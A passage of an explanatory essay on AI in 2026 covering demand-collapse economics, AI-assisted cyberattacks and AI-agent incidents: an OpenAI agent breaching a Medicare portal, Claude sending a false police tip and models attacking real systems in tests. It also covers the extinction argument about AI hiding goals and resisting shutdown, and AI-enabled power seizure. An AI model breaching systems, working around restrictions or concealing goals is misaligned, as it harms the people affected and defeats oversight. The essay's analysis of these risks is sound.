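Neither Korinek and Suh's model nor Restrepo's can test whether the economy would collapse for lack of buyers, because neither allows for unsold goods. Korinek and Suh assume a single household that owns everything and spends or invests all its income, and Restrepo assumes that the economy uses all its workers and computers.

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published a widely read scenario in which firms replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and struggling firms cut costs by buying more AI. Unemployment in the scenario passes 10 per cent. After publication, shares in several companies that Citrini had named fell. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* pointed out that the scenario had no explicit model, so readers couldn't tell what made the economy crash.

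Suppose that, in the example above, there are no transfers, and owners spend and invest only 40 per cent of their 190, leaving the rest idle. They buy 76 worth of goods and workers buy 10, so demand is 86 in an economy that can produce 200, and goods worth 114 go unsold.

The problem gets worse if firms respond by producing less. If output falls to 86 and workers and owners divide the income as before, they will buy only 37 in the next round. Spending that doesn't depend on current income, such as state pensions or purchases out of savings, would stop the fall. If such spending were 50, output would settle at about 88, down from 100 before AGI.

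But owners who spend only 40 per cent of their income would have caused a slump in the old economy too. They would have spent 16 of their old income of 40, so demand would have been 76 against an output of 100. Automation makes the gap much larger by moving income to people who leave most of it idle. Firms or governments usually borrow and use what savers don't spend. Whether automation causes a slump therefore depends on whether they would still do so after AGI.

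Albrecht thinks they would. Income that moves from workers to owners is still spent, because owners consume some of it and their savings pay for investment. Spending on AI hardware is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year above its 2022 level. Albrecht argues that Citrini's scenario requires consumer spending to collapse while investment booms, and that Citrini never explains how both could happen. He also notes that every dollar of output is someone's income, which is true by definition but doesn't rule out a slump, because output and income can fall together.

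Falling prices could help as well. Tyler Cowen's answer in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) is a flat no. He expects AI to produce plenty of things worth buying, and prices to fall until people can afford them. If buyers had a fixed 86 to spend, a price cut of 57 per cent would let them buy the whole 200. However, the prices buyers pay are other people's incomes, so incomes would fall too. The lasting help comes from savings buying more when prices drop, but in this example most of the savings belong to the owners, who are the ones not spending. People with mortgages would also owe the same amount out of smaller incomes.

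A central bank can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing, but not far below zero, because savers would switch to cash. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, shows that heavy saving by the rich need not end in a slump. In the model, AI shifts income to owners who save a lot, their saving lowers interest rates, and cheap finance supports an economy with far more machines and higher wages. But the economy gets there only if investors are over-optimistic about AI for long enough to build the machines. If they lose confidence too early, the economy returns to where it began.

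Governments could also raise demand. Capital Economics considers a fall in demand plausible if a few technology firms save their excess profits, but notes that governments could tax those profits and spend the money, and that they intervened on a large scale in the pandemic. In this example, the transfer of 50 would raise demand only to 116, because owners would cut their own spending by 20. To reach 200 through transfers alone, a government would have to take all 190. It would do better to borrow the idle money and spend it.

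The owners might still have little reason to spend. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas follows the economist Luis Garicano in suggesting that rich people may already have enough. If broad automation moves income to them from workers who would have spent it, demand could fall far enough to shrink the economy. The summary of Imas's other essay includes the reply that people want to have more than their neighbours, a wish that is never satisfied. A billionaire who needs no more cars may still compete for the best painting. But buying an old painting only passes the money to its seller, and output rises only if the seller or a later recipient spends it on something new.

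The opposite problem, too little saving, could also hold the economy back. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) points out that workers' savings help pay for new machines. If automation cuts wages too fast, workers can end up saving less, which leaves less money for further automation. The paper calls the point at which machines earn enough to pay for further automation "breakaway". After that, falling wages no longer threaten investment. Owners can't cause both problems at once, because in Citrini's story they save more than anyone invests, while before breakaway they save too little to pay for the machines.

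### Firms that automate away each other's customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why firms would cause a fall in demand that hurts them all. In their model, each firm keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker, but shares with its rivals the sales lost when that worker spends less.

Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 and AI can do the same work for 30, which saves the firm 70. The worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income, for instance by finding another job, and would have spent half of the 70 still lost on this industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If the industry has seven equal firms, the one that automated loses only 5 of those sales, so it gains 65 while the industry as a whole gains 35. Each further task is harder to automate, so firms stop at some point, but in this example they automate almost twice as much as they would if they decided together.

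More competition makes this worse, because each firm bears less of the damage. A monopolist would bear all of it and automate the right amount for the industry. An agreement among rivals wouldn't last, since each firm would gain by breaking it. Better AI also widens the gap if it lets a firm produce more and take customers from its rivals, because the others do the same and no firm gains an advantage. The only policy in the paper that fully corrects the problem is a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm that automating it does to rivals.

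At its worst, the trap leaves firms poorer than if none of them had automated. Suppose AI costs 80 a task, so that it saves only 20, and is equally easy to use for every task. Each of the seven firms still automates everything, because it saves 20 on each task and loses only 5 in sales. But the industry as a whole loses 35 in sales on each task, so profits fall by 15 a task.

This trap applies more to mediocre AI than to AGI. If AI is very cheap and easy to install, firms save more than they lose in sales, so full automation is best for the owners as a group, though workers still lose their wages.

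Output doesn't collapse in the model either. In the basic version, a task produces the same amount whether a worker or AI does it, so weaker demand lowers prices and profits but not production. This version also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax that assumption, spending by owners reduces the excess automation but doesn't end it. In the example where AI saves 70, firms automate 86 per cent more than they would if they decided together. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, the excess would still be 75 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the trap as a possible weakness in the economy, and say that displacement has not yet reached the scale needed to test it.

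Some of Albrecht and Cowen's criticisms of Citrini also apply to the paper, although they published them days before it appeared. Money that customers save when prices fall, or that owners earn from automation, can create demand in other industries. The paper argues that a single-industry model understates the danger because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. Both effects are real, and a model of one industry can't show which is larger.

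### Abundance, poverty or collapse

The models produce different futures mainly because they make different assumptions about work, ownership and spending.

| Outcome | Work | Ownership | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages grow with output | Important tasks stay with people, and owners build machines fast enough to keep workers scarce | Matters less, because most people can live on wages | People spend or invest what they earn |
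| Abundance without much work | Machines can do nearly everything | Workers own a large part of the capital or receive transfers | People spend or invest what they earn |
| Mass poverty amid growth | Machines can do nearly everything | A few people own the capital and share little | Owners spend or invest what they earn, mostly with each other |
| Collapse of output | Machines replace workers quickly | A few people own the capital and share little | Owners leave much of their income idle, and neither prices, interest rates nor governments close the gap |

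A collapse that starts with too little saving would be a separate case and probably temporary, because slower automation would let wages and savings recover.

If machines can do nearly everything, mass poverty amid growth is a more plausible danger than collapse. Such poverty requires only that a few people own the machines and keep most of the income. A collapse also requires the owners to leave much of that income idle, and governments and central banks to fail to respond. Owners would have strong reasons to demand a response, because most of the 190 would disappear if nobody bought what their machines produced. They would lose nothing from poverty amid growth, so workers would have to rely on their votes or on the owners' generosity.

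## Incident reports and tests: the technological risks

Altman also asked for defences against threats that aligned models would not prevent. AI-assisted cyberattacks are one such threat. Other incidents in 2026 were alignment failures, in which AI systems did things nobody had asked them to do.

News reports often don't distinguish between actual harm, near misses and test results. A test can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but not that any criminal has used it to do so.

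### Cyberattacks

The best-known results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced on 7 April, come from tests. Over a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old. *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's technical post as saying that the oldest was a 27-year-old bug, since fixed, in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The model could also write programs that exploit the flaws, a step that had always slowed attackers down, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*.

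The technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gave details of only some of the flaws. Publishing the rest would have helped attackers, but without those details outsiders had to rely for most of the count on the word of a company with a commercial interest in the model.

A software flaw has to be found before anyone can fix or exploit it. In Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

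By 24 November, however, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, across several sectors. Criminals were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which let AI agents carry out much of a break-in. Developers had built this software for companies to test their own defences. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

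The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what they did. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can spot them easily, at least for now. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

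This is the best evidence against the more alarming accounts, but many organisations have neglected good practice for years and avoided the consequences partly because attackers had limited time. AI agents can search an entire network cheaply and without tiring. Horne therefore expected a possibly "unprecedented" rise in incidents from old weaknesses alone. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post, thought AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences weren't yet reliable enough.

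A week later the NCSC discussed a more worrying test result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The result doesn't contradict the agency's November judgement, which concerned the cheap open models and resold access that criminals were using, but that judgement may no longer hold if criminals get models as good as these two.

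On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been hitting critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The title of its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), is misleading. An executive order told federal agencies to call any kind of AI "super intelligence", and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) explains that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

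The FBI gave no number of incidents and named no victims. It had good reasons, since details can embarrass victims and warn suspects, but without them nobody can tell whether the campaigns did serious damage. Skinner (2026) adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a second federal agency had responded to "numerous" such attacks. Widespread outages had hit American agencies a few weeks earlier, but officials blamed technical faults for most of them.

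AI companies can't supply the missing numbers. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid detection.

The autumn's attacks support Altman's claim that safety needs more than aligned models. Better alignment at OpenAI would have done little to stop someone running Artex on an open model. Fixing old weaknesses would have stopped most of the attacks, and thousands of organisations that don't build AI would have to do that work.

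### Biology

The fear about biology is that a chatbot could help someone with no training make a dangerous pathogen. The obvious test is to give two groups of novices the same task, one with the model and one with only the internet, and compare the results. Even a large difference in their written plans would not settle whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, because growing a virus also takes materials and practical skill that a written plan doesn't provide.

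The companies have added safeguards before settling whether their models need them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter safeguards against helping anyone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution, because it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. Its newest model, released in November 2026, comes in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

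Restricting a product costs money, so these decisions are decent evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously. They are much weaker evidence that a novice could succeed, because it makes sense for a company to act on a modest probability when waiting for proof might allow an outbreak.

Laboratories and governments also have an unusually strong reason to withhold the details, because an attacker could learn what to ask a model from a full account of where it helped. This makes it hard for outsiders to check the results, whether reassuring or frightening.

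### Systems acting against instructions

The most serious misbehaviour case for a government involved an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and turned to another. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the government until 10 September, and it used an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office took nine days to hear of it.

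The breach did some harm, since the agent took data it had no right to, but it was a near miss for patients. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or patients' records, though this finding comes from the company that built the agent. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, calling the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". His government set up a taskforce.

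OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent had reached four Australian government systems. It also cites a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

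In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but it chose what to publish, and its readers included investors and customers, so the six reports don't show how common such behaviour is.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites, running commands on a server and reaching data it was not supposed to have. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so few outsiders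 can check that judgement.

One case did become public in detail. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune reported that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the incident was a near miss. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic almost three months later.

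In July, Anthropic disclosed more serious incidents, in which several of its models attacked real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public code library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the models had been told they were in a simulation, and attributes the incidents to human error.

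That explanation is only partly right. Anthropic later edited a transcript to make clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. However, the models never went beyond the exercises they had been given, never tried to hide their actions and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

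Behaviour of this kind seems to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, says the model worked around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. At the first rate, a model that produced ten million responses a day could still work around restrictions up to a thousand times a day. The figures count only the cases Anthropic noticed.

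Anthropic had earlier found frontier models doing far worse things in tests that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The victims were fictional and the researchers had designed the situations to tempt the models, so the tests are weak evidence of how often models would do such things in an office. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

### Why incidents cannot settle the question of extinction

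None of these systems could have killed everyone, and neither side of the argument about extinction claims otherwise. Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. Someone who expects superintelligence to be fatal could fully accept this argument, because they fear systems that people can no longer switch off. Neither the safe use of current systems nor their smaller failures can prove whether a much more powerful system would cause a catastrophe.

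Some invented numbers show how little the incidents should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone starts with a 5 per cent chance of extinction, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Incidents like those of 2026 might have been 95 per cent likely if advanced AI will eventually kill everyone and 90 per cent likely if it won't, since there would be criminals and badly behaved agents in either case. The new estimate is

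(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 per cent. A year with no incidents would have been more surprising, and would have lowered the estimate to 2.6 per cent, which is still a long way from zero.

The incidents can test parts of the argument that AI poses an extinction risk. For example, they show that developers have so far been unable to reliably get a system to do what they intend.

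### The argument for extinction and its main objection

Yudkowsky, whose videos Moreno-Gama had watched, is one of the argument's best-known defenders. The argument assumes that developers will one day build superintelligence, and that they will train it rather than write its goals by hand. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, but many different goals can produce that behaviour while people are checking, so the system may end up pursuing something its developers never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and computers, and much harder to reach once someone switches the system off. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reasons to gain power, resist correction, and behave well until resistance was likely to succeed. If it was also far better than people at planning, science and persuasion, it would probably succeed. People might then die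 simply because the system had another use for the things they need to live.

Critics of this argument can accept that AI systems misbehave and still doubt that one would develop a lasting goal of its own. The agents that misbehaved in 2026 mostly went too far in doing what someone had asked. The one in Australia was looking for figures on medical spending, and Anthropic describes most of its October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview found no long-term strategic deception. If failures stay this narrow and visible, developers can correct each generation of models before building a more capable one, which is also the reasoning behind OpenAI's iterative deployment.

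Defenders reply that companies are training agents to work for longer and get past more obstacles, so persistence may grow into something more dangerous. They also point out that developers can correct only the failures they notice, and a system capable of hiding its goals would look well behaved. The second point is logically sound, but it makes good behaviour almost worthless as evidence, so it is hard to say what could ever reassure them.

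The objection is a good reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, since several uncertain steps would have to go wrong in a row. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because it relies on developers catching each failure in time. OpenAI took almost two months to notice that its agent, which wasn't trying to hide, had broken into the Medicare portal.

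## Concentration of power: OpenAI's principles and the market figures

A few people could gain dangerous power from AI even if every system did exactly what its owners wanted. Altman ranks this danger alongside losing control of the technology. It is easier to measure than the risk of extinction because companies report how many users they have and how much they earn.

### Altman's choice and the five principles

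In *Our principles*, signed on 26 April 2026, Altman presents a choice between a future where "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence and hold power through it, and one where people hold power "in a decentralized way". He much prefers the second, so he wants OpenAI to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible.

There are other possibilities, such as a government controlling superintelligence. In June, when OpenAI filed for a stock market listing, Altman argued against control by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). A few companies could also control AI while letting everyone use it, which is more awkward for him because this is roughly how OpenAI works now.

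The five principles are:

- **Democratization.** Everyone should have access to AI, and democratic processes should settle the key decisions about it, "not just" AI laboratories.
- **Empowerment.** Users should have very broad freedom. OpenAI will be cautious where it is unsure about harm and relax its limits as evidence comes in.
- **Universal prosperity.** Governments may need "new economic models" so that everyone shares in the gains, and the industry must build enough data centres to make AI cheap.
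- **Resilience.** No laboratory can make the future safe alone, so OpenAI will work with others on new risks and spend much of its Foundation's money on this.
- **Adaptability.** OpenAI will change its positions as it learns, and will explain when, how and why.

As an example of how the principles might change, Altman says OpenAI may for a period trade some empowerment for more resilience. This is sensible, since a company might need to hold back a model that could help design a pathogen until doctors had a defence. But Altman promises only to explain such a decision, not to let anyone else make it. In August, SiliconANGLE quoted him criticising people who say "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". His own trade differs from theirs mainly in size, and he has not said what its limit would be.

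He also uses universal prosperity to justify habits that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while OpenAI's revenue is relatively small. More data centres should make AI cheaper for everyone, but they also make it harder for a newcomer to catch up with OpenAI. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* describes a similar tension between caution about safety and reaching more people, which in practice means releasing products faster and competing harder.

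### What changed from the 2018 charter

OpenAI wrote its charter eight years earlier, when it was still only a nonprofit. The two texts differ on several subjects:

| Subject | 2018 charter | 2026 principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and help it | Work with "other AGI efforts" at times to solve serious problems before going further |
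| Power | Avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist the concentration of power, widen access and share key decisions |
| Whom OpenAI serves | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, with conflicts of interest kept small | No statement of duty |
| Staying at the forefront | Necessary, because advocacy alone would not influence AGI enough | Huge purchases of computing power, as a route to prosperity |
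| Research | Publish less as risks grow, but share more work on safety, policy and standards | No promise to publish |
| Definition of AGI | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | None |

Altman's new text is stronger on power than the charter. The charter covered harmful uses of AI, while Altman also commits OpenAI to wide access and to ensuring that laboratories don't make decisions alone. He focuses much less on AGI, using the term twice, compared with twelve times in the charter.

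The biggest loss is the promise to help a rival, which Euronews noted the next day. OpenAI feared a late race to AGI that left no time for safety, so it would typically stop competing and help once a suitable rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If OpenAI kept racing, a laboratory one year ahead of it could spend at most a year on extra safety tests before losing its lead, but it could take longer if OpenAI stopped and sent its researchers to help.

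The clause works well with two competitors but badly with four, because the others would keep racing, so it had become hard to apply by 2026. OpenAI would also have had to judge whether a company competing for its customers was safety-conscious enough to deserve its help. And combining the two leading laboratories would put more power in one place, which Altman wants to avoid. Someone who believed in decentralized power could have dropped the promise for that reason.

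Altman does not give this or any other reason, although he promises in the same text to explain changes to OpenAI's principles. His replacement for the charter's promise commits OpenAI to periods of cooperation but never to giving up the lead. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in late June, so it has not clearly withdrawn the old promise, and a rival that asked for help under the charter could not be sure whether OpenAI would give it.

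OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). This is weak evidence about how it builds AI, especially since Altman still lists making safe systems among the company's tasks.

### Access, a say and a share

"Democratization" can mean access to AI, a say in decisions about it, or a share in its ownership and gains, and people can have any one of these without the others. Altman's democratization principle covers access and a say. He addresses shared gains under universal prosperity and does not mention shared ownership.

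A student with a free ChatGPT account has access to the chatbot, but no vote on what it refuses to do and no share of OpenAI's profits. Voters whose parliament bans a model that can design viruses have had a say in how AI is used, but as a result they don't have access to that model. Someone whose pension fund holds Microsoft shares indirectly owns a small part of OpenAI and will gain if it grows, even if they have never used ChatGPT or influenced a decision about it.

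OpenAI has done most to provide access. Its *Public policy agenda* reports that as many women as men use its tools, that it has more users both under and over 30 than any other AI platform, and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. Equal use by women and men is an achievement for a new technology. The age claim mostly restates that OpenAI has the most users. The income claim is weaker still, because the vast majority of the world's workers earn less than $100,000. If only a bare majority of OpenAI's users did, rich people would be heavily over-represented.

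Wider access can increase a company's power. If a country's schools and hospitals come to depend on ChatGPT, OpenAI can do them more harm by raising the price or withdrawing a model. A regulator that could overrule OpenAI would protect those schools and hospitals better than giving out more free accounts would.

### Users, revenue and computing power

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products each week. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion users a month. The two figures can't be compared directly, because someone who opens an app once a month counts in a monthly total but may not count in a given week. OpenAI's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably a good deal higher. The figures also can't be added to count AI users, because many people use both.

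OpenAI is hardly an unchallenged monopoly, and its revenue has fluctuated more than its user numbers might suggest. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was earning at an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared alongside news that the rate had not risen by the end of November and that quarterly results were almost 20 per cent below OpenAI's projections. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, by contrast, had grown more than twelvefold in a year. Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI's last reported revenue by April, when Altman wrote his blog post.

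But very few companies can afford to compete at this level. Deutscher also reports that by July OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres. That equals thirteen years of its revenue at the November rate, so OpenAI is relying on rapid growth and on investors. The figure counts contracts, and much of the computing power they cover doesn't exist yet. OpenAI might never use all of it.

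Open-weight models are the main limit on these companies' power, because anyone with suitable hardware can run one and its developer can't take it back. The best Chinese open models are still some months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although SiliconANGLE reported in August that they had caught up. How much that lag matters depends on how fast the best models improve. The top score on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects, rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months. At that average pace, a model six months behind would complete about 18 fewer projects in every hundred.

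The real gap is wider, because the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models that their own staff can use for research. Access is unequal even after a release. For example, only approved organisations can use one version of Anthropic's newest model. A count of a billion users therefore includes people with access to any AI and doesn't measure how many have the strongest.

### How concentrated the market is

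Competition authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results. For four companies with made-up shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, which gives big companies extra weight. The largest company here has four times the share of the smallest but adds sixteen times as much to the index. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Five equal companies score 2,000, so any market with five companies or fewer is highly concentrated by this standard.

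User numbers can't supply shares for the AI market, because the companies count users differently and the same person may use several products. The revenue figures from April allow a rough calculation. OpenAI was then earning $25 billion a year and Anthropic $30 billion. If the whole market was worth *T* billion dollars, those two companies alone contributed

(100 × 25 ÷ *T*)² + (100 × 30 ÷ *T*)² = 15,250,000 ÷ *T*²

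This falls to 1,800 when *T* is about 92. The market would therefore have been below the threshold only if a great many small developers had together earned at least $37 billion a year. If Google alone had earned that $37 billion, the index would have been about 3,400. Small developers are very unlikely to have earned two thirds as much as the two leaders combined, so the market was probably highly concentrated. The calculation can't be more exact because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently.

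The answer also depends on which models count as part of the market. If customers can switch to free open-weight models, the companies have less power over prices than their revenue implies. If customers need a frontier model, the market has so few sellers that it is highly concentrated however they divide the sales.

The index measures a company's likely power over prices, but Altman is worried about political power. Ten equal companies would score only 1,000 even if one of them had a model that could overthrow a government, while a monopoly in spellcheckers would score 10,000 without threatening anyone's freedom.

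### Who owns and controls OpenAI

When the reorganisation closed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft still held about 27 per cent in March 2026, according to a bubbles.town account of its quarterly filing. Microsoft had invested $11.8 billion, and its stake was worth about $230 billion at OpenAI's valuation that spring of $852 billion.

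The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company's shares, but it appoints every director and can replace them at any time. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and buyers will therefore share in its gains but have no right to choose its board. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the restructuring, confirms that the Foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. It adds that the Foundation's right to dismiss directors is "non-exclusive", so somebody else can dismiss them too.

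The two boards are nearly the same, although this structure formally gives a charity strong control over one of the world's most powerful companies. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors at the reorganisation, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. If the Foundation wanted to remove the company's directors for neglecting its mission, most of its own directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves.

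Altman's quick return after the nonprofit's board fired him in 2023 is another reason for caution, because legal control has little effect if staff and investors can make it too difficult for the board to use.

The Foundation is also meant to give the public a share of the gains. EconoTimes reports that the Foundation's stake and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That year it gave away about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. This comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation took its new form only in October. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), it has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. But the people who benefit have no vote on how the Foundation spends the money.

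Other investors no longer face the cap on returns that OpenAI introduced in 2019. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap and the charter's promise to help a rival as protections against racing for profit. It said that the cap removed an incentive to "capture value without bound" and so to risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Muppidi's *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart* explains that the restructuring gave investors ordinary shares, with no theoretical limit on their gains. By OpenAI's earlier reasoning, the company now has a stronger incentive to take risks. The Foundation, which oversees the company, has the same incentive because the value of its shares can also rise without limit.

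### How the Musk lawsuit ended

Musk's lawsuit could have tested whether OpenAI was entitled to make these changes. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity and enriching themselves. He wanted Altman removed from the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit permanently, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get sole control. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, so both sides had a commercial interest in the result.

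The three-week trial in Oakland ended on 18 May 2026. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. The jurors took less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

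OpenAI therefore won without any court deciding whether it had broken its promises. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal the next day, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports. The appeal looks unlikely to succeed, because whether he sued too late is a question of fact, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's factual findings. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

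The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues more broadly that lawsuits by private individuals are a poor way to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. Most people who might object have no standing to sue, and the few who do may sue late or have motives of their own. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated with OpenAI for almost a year before the restructuring, are better placed to hold a nonprofit to its purpose.

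At the trial, Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. His testimony matches the ring of power argument in his blog post, but it also supported his defence.

### How a small group could seize power

People who try to seize power have always needed many others to help them. A president who refuses to leave office needs soldiers to guard the palace, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, and coups have failed because soldiers would not fire on a crowd. If AI systems could do all these jobs, the president would need only the few people who controlled the AI.

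Better alignment would make this worse, because an aligned system would help an owner who wanted to stage a coup unless its developers had made it refuse. A developer might train a model to secretly serve one person. If governments and armies then bought the model, that person could gain power over them before anyone noticed.

The group could misuse its power even if it started out with no bad intentions. Executives and politicians behave better partly because they need customers, voters and colleagues. If they no longer needed these people, they could ignore their complaints and might eventually stop hearing them.

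The argument requires a big lead over everyone else. Anthropic's rise suggests that such leads are fragile at present, and a government with armed forces could stop a company long before it raised a robot army. But a short lead could become decisive if AI took over the work of improving AI. If one laboratory stays six months ahead of its nearest rival and the power of AI systems doubles every year, its best system is about 1.4 times as powerful as the rival's. If power doubles every month, its best system is 64 times as powerful. People who fear a seizure of power and people who think competition will prevent one probably disagree mainly about whether progress will ever accelerate that much.

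### Why spreading AI could be dangerous

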